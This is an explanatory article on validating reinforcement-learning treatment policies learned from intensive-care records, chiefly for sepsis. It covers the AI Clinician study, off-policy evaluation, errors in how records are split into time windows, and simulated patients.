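# Validating treatment policies learned from health records when the best treatment is unknown

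## Why a learned treatment policy cannot be checked against a known best one

A treatment policy is a rule that gives a treatment, or probabilities of several treatments, for each recorded patient state. Researchers learn such rules from electronic health records, usually for illnesses in which doctors adjust treatment repeatedly, hoping the rule will do better than the doctors whose records it came from. It is hard to find out whether it would, because nobody knows the best policy for these illnesses and the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received.

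The usual example is sepsis, in which an infection has led to life-threatening organ failure. Besides giving antibiotics, intensive care doctors can adjust the doses of two treatments. Intravenous fluids fill the circulation so that blood reaches the organs, though a patient can get too much. Vasopressors are drugs, chiefly norepinephrine, that raise blood pressure but have their own risks.

For example, a 64-year-old woman with sepsis reaches intensive care at midnight with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. In the first four hours, the team gives her half a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. At four in the morning her blood pressure is still low, so they start norepinephrine at a low dose and slow the fluid. At eight they reassess her and change both doses. Over three days they make 18 such decisions, one every four hours, and she is alive 90 days later.

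Her record now holds one sequence of doses and one outcome. It doesn't show whether she would have recovered sooner with norepinephrine at midnight, or whether another litre of fluid would have killed her. If each decision offers 25 combinations of doses, 18 decisions allow about 10²⁵ different sequences, and she received only one of them. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with three yes-or-no choices (ventilator, sedation, vasopressor), where seven of the eight possible courses are unobserved.

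There is also no agreed best treatment to look up. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on low-certainty evidence. For patients whose organs still lack blood flow after that, the guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, also with low certainty. The usual order, fluid first and then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, rests on very low-certainty evidence. The guidelines give firmer advice on an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mm Hg, but that target does not determine which mix of fluid and vasopressor to use to reach it.

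### The missing label

A diagnostic model is much easier to check than a treatment policy. To test a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, specialists can label a thousand photographs, and researchers can count how many the model reads the same way. The labels don't depend on the model's output. A model that predicts death is only a little harder to check, because researchers must wait to see who dies and then compare the outcomes with the predictions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "what will happen" with "what should be done", and only the first has an answer that later appears in the record.

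With a treatment policy, the comparison stops being valid at the first disagreement. Tang and Wiens (2021) explain in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, from the same state, the policy being evaluated may choose a different treatment from the one the clinicians chose. The recorded outcome is then the result of the clinicians' choice, not the policy's. The disagreement also affects later entries. If the woman had received norepinephrine at midnight, her blood pressure at four would have been different, and the four o'clock entry in her record would no longer describe her condition.

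Agreement with the doctors' own doses does not measure a policy's quality. If those doses were the labels, a policy that copied them perfectly would score 100 per cent without improving treatment, and any improvement on them would lower the score. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a label specifies the desired output, whereas past treatment decisions may have been poor. Agreement still carries some information, since a policy that differs from clinicians' decisions everywhere is suspect.

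### State, reward and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A state summarizes the patient at one moment by age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. An action is the treatment for the next interval, here a pair of doses. A reward is the score that follows each action, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the patient's stay. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses a sepsis set-up in which every reward is zero until the last interval, when the reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

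A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average return if it treated the whole patient population:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here t numbers the decisions, rₜ is the reward at decision t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over patients and over chance events in the course of an illness.

In a worked example, Gottesman and colleagues set the reward at +100 for survival and −100 for death, the discount factor γ at 0.95, and the average stay at 13 intervals. If a fraction m of the patients die, the policy's value is roughly γ¹³ × (100(1 − m) − 100m). With their recorded mortality of 21 per cent, this is about 30. If nobody died, it would still be only about 50, because discounting shrinks a reward that arrives 13 intervals late. A policy's value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing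 the rewards, the discount factor and the length of stay used to calculate it.

Every study of this kind involves two policies. The clinicians' policy, known in the technical literature as the behaviour policy, is the treatment pattern that produced the records. No hospital has it written down, so researchers estimate it, in the simplest case by counting how often clinicians gave each dose in each state. The learned policy, known as the target or evaluation policy, is the one being evaluated.

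In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from stored records without trying any action on a patient, whereas a program learning a board game can play a bad move, lose, and try another. A common method estimates the return that would follow each action in each state, then recommends the action with the highest estimate. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of the finished policy from the same kind of records, which a different policy produced.

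The best policy, π*, is the one with the highest value. Ideally, validation would measure how far a learned policy π falls short of it, V(π*) − V(π). Tang and Wiens state the aim of offline learning as keeping this gap small, since stored data cannot be relied on to identify π* itself. Neither value can be calculated directly from the records, because π* is unknown and no patient has been treated under π. Researchers can still make a weaker comparison, between V(π) and the value of the clinicians' policy, which is the average return of the patients in the records.

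### What the records have to contain

Even the weaker comparison needs two things from the data.

One requirement is coverage, also called positivity or overlap. Clinicians must sometimes have given the treatments that the learned policy recommends, in similar patients. If doctors never withheld vasopressors from patients in deep shock, their records cannot show what withholding them does, though a learning algorithm can still produce an estimate. Gottesman and colleagues saw this problem when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated an option with almost no data above options with poor recorded outcomes. Adding more patients improves thin coverage only if some of them received the rare treatment.

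The other requirement is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which is bias from factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome but are missing from the data. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so a naive comparison makes the drug look lethal. If the records include severity of illness, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. But some of the signs doctors act on are never recorded as numbers. The SCCM guidelines list mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs of unstable shock that doctors should recognise by physical examination. A doctor who sees mottled skin may start a vasopressor at once, but in a table of blood pressures and laboratory values, that patient can look identical to one without mottled skin who got no drug and lived.

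Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test on the same data can establish that every confounder is present. Someone who knows the disease has to argue for it. A larger database can reduce the problem of thin coverage, but if every record lacks the same confounder, adding records makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

### Average benefit, safety and realism

"Does the policy work?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

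Comparing the values of two policies shows which is better on average across the whole population, but not whether either is safe in particular cases. Suppose that, in every thousand patients, a policy prevents 30 deaths among those with ordinary septic shock and causes 10 among those with heart failure. Its value goes up, but a cardiologist would still be right to want it kept away from her patients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar divergence in experiments on a suite of test problems, where the effectiveness of treatment and the safety of the patient's course did not always improve together.

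Many studies build a simulator, a model that generates a patient's next state after a treatment, and run the learned policy on it. The simulated courses, called rollouts, may not resemble real illness, and a wrong simulator can reward a bad policy. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such models, warns that learning from one can amplify the bias in the data used to build it.

A policy's safety, its benefit and the realism of the simulator used to test it are separate questions, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A policy that imitates the doctors exactly adds no danger but also no benefit. A perfectly realistic simulator may show that a policy is terrible. A good policy may look bad on a poor simulator, and nobody would discover the mistake because nobody would test the policy further.

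### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, October 2018) made sepsis the standard case. The researchers built a policy for fluids and vasopressors, which they named the AI Clinician. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States, recorded in a Philips database.

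For each admission, they took 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, and the fluids and drugs already given, over up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. They divided this time into 4-hour steps. A clustering algorithm then sorted the resulting patient snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group served as one state. Two more states represented death and discharge.

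Each action combined one of five dose levels for each of two treatments, giving 25 possible actions. For each treatment, one level meant none, and the other four were the quarters of the range of doses that clinicians had used. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one. The team used survival at 90 days as the outcome in the Boston data, and death in hospital in the Philips database, which lacked 90-day survival.

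Using 80 per cent of the Boston admissions, they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turned the counts into probabilities. They dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments that clinicians used. They then computed the policy with an algorithm called policy iteration. It starts with a random policy, calculates the expected return from every state, switches each state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

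The team did this 500 times with different samples and clusterings. They scored each resulting policy on the remaining 20 per cent of the Boston patients, using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose real treatment resembled the policy's advice. They kept the policy whose value had the highest lower confidence bound. A policy can come out best of 500 partly by luck, so the chosen one also needed testing on the second database.

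On the Philips data, the median estimate was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients had been on a vasopressor 17 per cent of the time, and would have been on one 30 per cent of the time under the AI Clinician's policy. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the policy's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians.

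If stays in the Philips data were about as long as the 14 steps typical of the Boston data, the rough formula above converts the clinicians' 56.9 into a mortality of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent the hospitals recorded, and converts 84.5 into less than 2 per cent. That is remarkably low for sepsis, which is a reason to examine the method closely before believing the figure. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), in discussing the system's potential, cites a later, more modest estimate of a fall in mortality from around 13 per cent to around 5.

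The study offered a second piece of evidence. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's advice, and it rose as the gap widened. Vasopressor doses matched closely 58 per cent of the time and fluid doses about 36 per cent. But patients were on a vasopressor only 17 per cent of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must come from moments when doctor and policy both chose no drug, and patients who need no vasopressor tend to survive anyway. (The 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which shares three authors with the AI Clinician study, found the same pattern for a policy that picked doses at random.)

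The evidence on the policy's safety in particular cases came mostly from its design. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of real treatment decisions agreed with the recommended one. In the other 237, clinicians chose the recommended treatment at most 5 per cent of the time.

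The same reply contains a check on the patient model's realism. The team used the model to simulate 2.5 million courses under the clinicians' policy, and 22.47 per cent ended in death, against 22.5 per cent in the data. The average length was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This good agreement shows that the model can reproduce ordinary care on average. It cannot show that the model is right about the AI Clinician's treatments, because there were no patients on those treatments to compare with.

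The team called for prospective trials in the original paper, and in 2019 they described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Researchers still build on its design, however. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose treatments but keeps the 4-hour steps and 25 dose combinations.

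Later studies often report several kinds of evidence because each has a different weakness. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which tests sepsis policies on simulated "digital twins" of patients, also reports an estimate from weighted real records. The weighted estimate becomes unstable when the learned policy differs much from the clinicians', and the simulated estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, including silent tests, which run the policy on live patient data without showing its advice to the treating staff.

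| Evidence | What it takes in | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the data | Times, doses, missing values, and how often clinicians gave each treatment | None by itself; an error here spoils the answers to all three |
| Simulated patients | A model fitted to the records, and the policy | Realism; average benefit only as far as the model is right |
| Off-policy evaluation | Recorded states, treatments and outcomes, with an estimate of the clinicians' policy, a model of returns, or both | Average benefit |
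| Clinician review | Single cases with the policy's advice, and the judgement of experts | Safety in particular cases |
| Silent test | Live patient data and the policy's hidden advice | Safety in particular cases, as far as the advice alone can show it |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes of patients whom chance assigned to the policy or to usual care | Average benefit, and harms common enough to count |

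## Errors made when hospital records are turned into a decision problem

A hospital record is a list of events with times: a blood pressure at 00:10, a lactate result at 01:35, a new pump rate at 04:05. Most algorithms for learning or evaluating a policy require a regular sequence of states, actions and rewards, so researchers have to convert the records first. The conversion can introduce errors that no later calculation on the converted data will find.

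### From a list of events to a sequence of decisions

Sun and Tang (2025) describe a typical conversion in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They used MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. From each stay, they kept up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis and up to 52 hours after it, and divided that period into windows of equal length.

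For each time window, Sun and Tang made a row of 33 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate and lactate, and five background facts, such as age and weight. Some researchers use a row like this directly as the state. Sun and Tang instead trained a neural network to compress all the rows up to that point into one state, so that it would carry some of the patient's history. They kept the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations, which are based on the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a window.

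Many cells in such a table start out empty, because staff measure blood pressure far more often than lactate. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a common method to fill them, carrying the last value forward or, if there is none, using the median for that measurement. A lactate result from 2 a.m. can therefore still appear in the noon row, with nothing to mark it as ten hours old. Drawing a straight line between results would be worse, because it would fill earlier rows using a result that was not yet available.

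The last element is the reward, which Sun and Tang set at +100 if the patient was alive at discharge or at the end of the extracted record, and 0 otherwise. They did not discount rewards when evaluating policies, so a policy's value is the percentage of patients expected to survive. The clinicians scored 94.09, which fits the recorded mortality of 5.9 per cent. Mortality was much higher in the AI Clinician's Boston data, probably in large part because that team counted deaths up to 90 days, whereas Sun and Tang's records cover at most 80 hours.

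### When the state contains the effect of the treatment

Suppose the chart of the woman with pneumonia whose doctors started norepinephrine at four in the morning gives the averages below. The last two columns show which blood pressure goes into the state for each action, depending on how the researchers line up the windows.

| Window | Average arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Norepinephrine | State from the same window | State from the window before |
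|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 57 | None | 57 | No earlier window |
| 04:00–08:00 | 66 | Low dose, started at 04:00 | 66 | 57 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70 | Lower dose | 70 | 66 |

The doctors started a vasopressor because a patient's blood pressure was 57. If the state and action come from the same time window, the data wrongly show that the doctors gave nothing at 57 and started the drug at 66, just above the usual target of 65. The drug itself caused part of the rise to 66.

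An algorithm trained on such pairs may rate norepinephrine as harmful in the patients who need it. When a patient's average blood pressure stays low through the window despite norepinephrine, the drug has often failed, and many of these patients die. The misaligned data therefore make low pressure with norepinephrine look deadlier than it is. The leak is larger if the state includes the total treatment given so far, because a total that runs to the end of the window includes the dose the policy has to choose.

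The policy would also lack its usual input at the bedside, because at 04:00 nobody knows what her average pressure between 04:00 and 08:00 will be.

Shifting the alignment by one window fixes this error. In Sun and Tang's notation, the observation oₖ summarises the window from tₖ to tₖ₊₁, and the action aₖ is the treatment given in the next window, from tₖ₊₁ to tₖ₊₂. The low dose of norepinephrine now follows a pressure of 57 and precedes a pressure of 66, as it actually did.

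Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this error temporal misalignment and examine it in *Off by a beat*, a paper on sepsis treatment in *npj Digital Medicine*. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) draw on that work in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They recommend the shifted alignment because the treatment has already affected any observation made after it began, but they found that this alignment also has a fault.

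Suppose the woman's pressure collapses at 05:00 and a doctor raises the dose ten minutes later. Both events fall between 04:00 and 08:00. In the shifted data, the higher dose is paired with the state from before 04:00, when there was no collapse to respond to. The collapse then appears in the next state, as if the higher dose had caused it.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin. Among 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, they looked for cases where staff promptly raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, or lowered or stopped it after a low one. They found about 41,400 such pairs of readings and responses. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both events fell in the same window, so the shifted data reversed their order. Wider windows reversed more pairs.

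These figures are about what we would expect when staff respond quickly. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes. If the windows fall at random relative to the events, a reading and a response 14 minutes apart land in the same one-hour window about 77 per cent of the time (1 − 14/60), and in the same four-hour window about 94 per cent of the time. Nurses and doctors adjust vasopressors quickly too, so sepsis data probably have the same problem, though Frost and colleagues counted only insulin.

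Averaging values within a time window loses more information. A dangerously low glucose of 3 mmol/L and a later reading of 9 mmol/L average to a normal 6 mmol/L. If the dose of a drug changes two or three times within a window, averaging replaces those changes with a single dose that nobody chose.

### Why held-out patients do not expose the fault

Researchers usually test a policy on patients they kept out of training. This guards against a policy that fits chance features of the training patients, but not against misalignment, because the same program processes everyone's records. If the training states contain the effects of treatment, so do the test states, and a policy that relies on this leak can use it again in the test.

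The problem also affects off-policy evaluation. Weighted importance sampling, for example, compares how likely the recorded treatment was under the learned policy and under the clinicians' policy, given the recorded state. If that state describes the patient after the treatment began, both probabilities are based on the patient's condition at the wrong time. Testing the policy on a second hospital's data can show whether it depends on one hospital's habits, but the error will recur if researchers process those data with the same program.

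### Shorter and longer steps

One obvious response is to use shorter windows. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only 4-hour windows, a convention that comes largely from the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, keeping everything else as similar as they could.

All four versions used the same 18,377 stays, with 15 per cent set aside for the final test. The volume defining each fluid level increased in proportion to the length of the window, so the top level always meant at least 500 millilitres an hour, or two litres in a 4-hour window. The vasopressor levels were already rates, so they needed no change.

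Comparing the policies fairly was harder, because scoring each one only on data divided into steps of its own size would amount to using different test sets. Sun and Tang therefore scored policies of every step size on data of every step size, translating the actions when the step sizes differed.

To test a 4-hour policy on 1-hour data, they repeated its action for four steps. Testing a 1-hour policy on 4-hour data is harder, because the data contain no separate states for the later hours of each window. They took the action the policy recommended for the first hour and assumed that it continued for all four. They then added up the range of fluid this implied and chose the 4-hour fluid level that overlapped it most. For vasopressors, they took the highest level. Under this test, a 1-hour policy cannot respond to changes within the window, even though the ability to do so is the main reason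 for wanting such a policy.

They learned the policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, an algorithm that considers only actions clinicians took often enough in similar states. They tried two ways of estimating the clinicians' policy, which the algorithm requires. One was fixed in advance and looked up what clinicians did in the most similar recorded states. The other was a neural network trained alongside the treatment policy. For each pairing of policy step and data step, they chose the policy with the highest estimated value on separate validation patients, subject to a minimum effective sample size, and then evaluated it on the test patients.

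These are the weighted importance sampling scores with the fixed estimate. The clinicians' score is 94.09.

| Data step | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 96.26 | 97.58 | 93.33 |
| 2 hours | 93.48 | 95.16 | 91.35 | 91.80 |
| 4 hours | 94.87 | 94.87 | 94.92 | 94.37 |
| 8 hours | 94.12 | 94.13 | 92.66 | 94.06 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies learned with the fixed estimate did best overall and were the most stable. The pattern across step sizes changed with the neural network, and 9 of the 16 selected policies fell below the minimum effective sample size on the test patients, compared with 2 of 16 with the fixed estimate.

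The advantage of shorter steps is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Only one of the 16 scores in the table has a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above the clinicians' score, and the lower end of that interval is 94.12. The highest score, 97.58, has an effective sample size of about 26 patients. On 4-hour data, the 1-hour and 2-hour policies have the same score, which suggests that after translation they recommended nearly the same treatments. Most of the selected policies favoured no vasopressor and little fluid, and their choices differed substantially from the clinicians'.

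Shorter time steps also make evaluation harder. An 80-hour record contains 10 decisions at 8-hour steps and 80 at 1-hour steps, and with each extra decision the policy has another chance to differ from what the clinicians did. On the validation patients, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with 8-hour data but only about 80 with 1-hour data.

The comparison gives some reason to doubt the 4-hour convention, but it can't show which step size would be best for patients, because every score in it is an estimate from processed records.

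### Estimated and deployed performance in a simulator

Researchers can run a bad policy in a simulator without hurting anyone and compare its results with what the evaluation predicted. Frost and colleagues did this in two environments. LavaGap is a small grid where a program must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The UVA/Padova simulator models patients with type 1 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of insulin-control algorithms.

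They used 30 virtual patients and changed the diabetes simulator so that decisions about the insulin rate came at irregular intervals, from 10 minutes to 2 hours apart. A program trained to be competent but imperfect acted as the clinician and generated 10 million steps of records. They prepared these records in several ways. One version kept the true times of the decisions. An interpolated version treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, so a rate held for an hour became six decisions. Binned versions averaged the data over 2-hour or 4-hour windows and took the state from the window before the action, so the simpler timing error cannot explain the results.

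The researchers trained three algorithms on each version and tested the resulting policies in the simulator on virtual patients not used in training. The two algorithms that try to improve on the clinician clearly did so when they learned from the true times. Performance fell with interpolation, fell further with 2-hour windows and was worst with 4-hour windows. Every policy learned from 4-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60 per cent worse than policies learned from the unprocessed records. An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), gives the full grid results, in which only policies learned from the true times beat the program that generated the data.

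For the diabetes policies, Frost and colleagues also ran fitted Q evaluation, which predicts a policy's return from stored records. On the binned records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the simulated clinician's, but the policies actually only matched the clinician or did worse. A research team with only the binned records would have had what looked like good evidence for starting a trial.

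The predictions were reasonably accurate on interpolated records, even though the policies were mediocre. Interpolation misrepresents how often the policy can change the dose, but it leaves each glucose value and dose unchanged. Binning replaces them with averages and can reverse the order in which they occurred. The algorithm then finds treatments that do well in the binned records, and they also score well when evaluated on those same records.

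The size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis. The simulator spaced decisions at random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The intervals averaged a little over an hour, so a 4-hour window merged three or four decisions. The simulated patients also had only a few recorded variables, and a fuller record might preserve more of what averaging removes. Frost and colleagues did not test importance sampling, which works poorly with continuous doses, so we don't know how large its error would have been. But resampling to fixed intervals is common. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, published between 2016 and 2026, 43 had done it, and 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

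An alternative is a semi-Markov decision process, which keeps the recorded time between decisions, Δt, and makes the discount depend on it. The estimated return from a decision becomes r + γ^Δt V(s′), where r is the reward collected before the next decision and V(s′) is the expected return from the state s′ at that decision. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted three existing algorithms in this way in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. In test problems with variable times, only the adapted versions learned the best policy. The paper reported similar results on real records of treatment with warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes. Among the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues, only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

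### What more data cannot restore

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that a larger database can't make up for processing that has merged patients whom the evaluation needs to tell apart. Their result covers a single decision and assumes that the patient's full history accounts for any confounding.

For a history h and an action a, the evaluation weight is w(h, a) = π(a|h) / μ(a|h), where π is the learned policy and μ is the clinicians' policy. The learned policy's value is the average of weight times outcome. Lee and colleagues show that researchers can safely merge two histories into one record only if both histories have the same weight for every action that matters to the evaluation.

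For example, two patients may both have an average blood pressure of 66 over four hours, though one was steady at 66 and the other fell to 50 and recovered. Suppose doctors give norepinephrine to half the patients of each kind, and the learned policy gives it only to those whose pressure fell. The weight for norepinephrine is then 0 for the steady patient and 2 for the other. An analyst who has only the average can't tell which weight applies, even with data from a million more patients who average 66.

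The same paper has an example from HeartSteps, a trial of tailored suggestions for physical activity. A later version of the trial used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. Lee and colleagues grouped minute-by-minute step counts into wider bins and checked whether the grouped record still showed which side of the threshold a person was on. The side was unclear at 6 to 7 per cent of 6,590 time points with 5-minute bins, and at 33 to 51 per cent with 30-minute bins, depending on where the bins began. Adding the 40-minute total to the record resolved every case. A sepsis file with 4-hour windows might likewise be usable if it also kept the lowest blood pressure and the time of each dose change, provided the policy didn't depend on finer detail.

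### Checks a reader can make

Evaluating a policy on the same processed data cannot reveal errors in the processing, so readers have to check the processing itself. They can do most of these checks using only the methods section and sometimes the code.

- Find the clock times that the state and the action cover. If a paper uses one index t for both and gives no times, the code has to settle it.
- Ask whether staff could have known every value in the state when they made the decision. This includes values filled in later, averages and treatment totals. It also includes the choice of patients: a record that starts 28 hours before the onset of sepsis starts when nobody could be sure the patient would develop it.
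- Compare the window with the usual delay between a measurement and the response to it. If staff respond within 15 minutes and the window is four hours, most responses will share a window with whatever prompted them.
- Look for one real patient followed from the raw events to the finished rows. Reversed events are easy to spot in a single timeline and almost impossible to spot in a table of averages.
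- See whether the conclusion holds at another step size, with the same patients and the same test data. Agreement is mildly reassuring, though two step sizes can share a fault.
- Check the clinicians' value against the recorded death rate, using the paper's own reward and discount. A mismatch points to an error in the outcome, the reward or the selection of patients.
- Find out whether the researchers ever ran the policy on the original timed events, using only what was on record at each moment. This is the most useful check on the list, because it doesn't depend on the processed data being right.

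## Simulated patients and how their rollouts are compared with real records

Researchers can rerun a simulated patient with different treatments as often as they like, which they can't do with a stored record. In each run, called a rollout, the policy chooses a treatment at every step and the simulator returns the patient's next state, until the simulated patient dies, goes home or reaches a time limit. For example, a simulated woman with pneumonia could receive norepinephrine at midnight in one rollout and at 4 a.m. in another. Comparing the two is informative about the real patient only if the simulator responds to norepinephrine much as her body would have, which is hard to check.

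### Three ways to build a simulator

One way is to write the physiology down as equations. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which Frost and colleagues used in their experiment on time windows, is the best-known example. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe how it works. The inputs are a schedule of meals, the insulin doses and a set of numbers that define one virtual patient. The output is that patient's glucose and insulin levels over time. In simplified notation, two equations track the glucose in the blood, P, and in the tissues, T:

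dP/dt = L + M − B − K − k₁P + k₂T

dT/dt = k₁P − k₂T − U

L is the glucose that the liver releases, M is the glucose that comes from meals, B is the constant amount that the brain and red blood cells use, and K is the amount lost through the kidneys. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how fast glucose moves between blood and tissues. Insulin raises U, the uptake in the tissues, and lowers L.

The 2008 version of the simulator had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) reports that the Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator that year for tests of closed-loop control, in which an algorithm sets the insulin pump from glucose readings. The University of Virginia said that the agency then allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas on simulation evidence alone, which cut development time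 from several years to six months.

This simulator's 2008 equations poorly described low glucose, the main hazard of insulin treatment. For the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues made the effect of insulin grow as glucose falls below the patient's baseline, up to a limit reached at 60 mg/dl. They also added the hormone glucagon, which raises glucose. They checked the new insulin effect on 32 people with diabetes whose glucose researchers had lowered to 50 mg/dl with a controlled infusion.

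Sepsis has no equally well-tested set of equations. The AI Clinician team therefore estimated a table of transition probabilities from records, and *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned that approach into a simulator that anyone can download. The simulator is based on about 17,000 Boston admissions and has 716 states and the usual 25 dose combinations. Given a state and a dose combination, it draws the next state at random from the probabilities in the matching row of the table. If doctors gave a dose combination 40 times in a particular state, and the patient was in state 312 four hours later in ten of those cases, the probability of moving to state 312 is 0.25.

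The table has a separate estimate for a dose only if doctors gave it at least 20 times in that state (the AI Clinician team had required five). For any rarer dose, the simulator uses the average of the estimates for the doses that met the threshold. If a policy recommends a dose that doctors never gave in that state, the simulator therefore still produces an outcome, but that outcome contains no information about the untried dose.

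Choudhary and colleagues found that 78 per cent of simulated patients survive under random dosing and 88 per cent under the best policy for the table. In the AI Clinician's Boston data, 77.5 per cent of patients survived, so real doctors did about as well as random dosing does in the simulator. Random dosing is fairly mild here, because every dose that takes effect is one doctors often gave to similar patients. Still, it would be surprising if doctors' choices among those doses made no difference. More likely, the table has lost the details they were responding to. Choudhary and colleagues offer the simulator as a benchmark for algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

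*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) presents a benchmark with four simulated clinical tasks. Common algorithms performed inconsistently on it when drug responses varied and measurements were noisy or missing. Benchmarks like this are useful partly because researchers can calculate a policy's true value in the simulator, which also lets them test off-policy evaluation methods.

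The newest simulators are generative models, which learn to continue a patient's record. *EHR-MPC* uses a model similar to those behind chatbots but smaller, with 74.8 million parameters. The input is a sequence of coded events, such as a heart rate in a certain range, a drug given, a transfer or the passing of four hours. The output is a probability for each possible next event. The program adds one event to the sequence and repeats until 24 simulated hours have passed. To simulate a treatment, the researchers insert its code into the sequence. A second network then estimates the patient's risk of death or the change in an organ-failure score.

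The team trained this model on 36,930 intensive care patients from eight hospitals, 11 per cent of whom had a sepsis diagnosis. It processes 512 events at a time, whereas the median patient's record has about 20,000. A planning program uses the model to compare four options: a vasopressor, an antibiotic, a steroid or none of them. The program then recommends the option with the best predicted result.

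*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 4-hour steps and 25 dose combinations. Its simulator takes 42 variables, the patient's history so far and a candidate dose combination, and predicts each changing variable four hours later, including whether the patient is on a ventilator. From a 48-hour stretch, it also predicts the probability of death within 90 days. The team trained and tested it on 20,092 stays from MIMIC-IV. A language-model agent, SepsisAgent, tries several doses in the simulator before prescribing one, and part of its training took place entirely inside the simulator.

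### Tests against recorded care

Researchers can test a simulator's fidelity in several increasingly demanding ways. The easiest is to measure next-step error, in which the model receives a real patient's state and treatment and its prediction is compared with the next entry in the record. Most patients change little in four hours, so a model that always predicts no change can look accurate, and the error needs to be compared with a baseline.

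A harder test is a multi-step rollout under the recorded treatments. The researchers start from the woman's state at midnight and supply the doses she actually received, while the simulator generates everything else for three days. They compare the simulated blood pressures and laboratory values with her chart at each step. Because each prediction becomes the input for the next, this test reveals drift that a next-step test would miss.

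The next comparison is between groups of simulated and real patients. Both groups' values should have the same spread, extremes and correlations. An example from Wu and colleagues shows why correlations need checking. For a man who receives a medium amount of fluid, the simulator returns a blood pressure of 104.8 over 38.8 and a mean pressure of 80.7. The usual rule, which adds a third of the difference between the two readings to the lower one, gives a mean of about 61. Each number is possible alone, but one patient wouldn't have all three at once. In the next simulated state, the level of a liver enzyme in the blood is −10.7, which is impossible.

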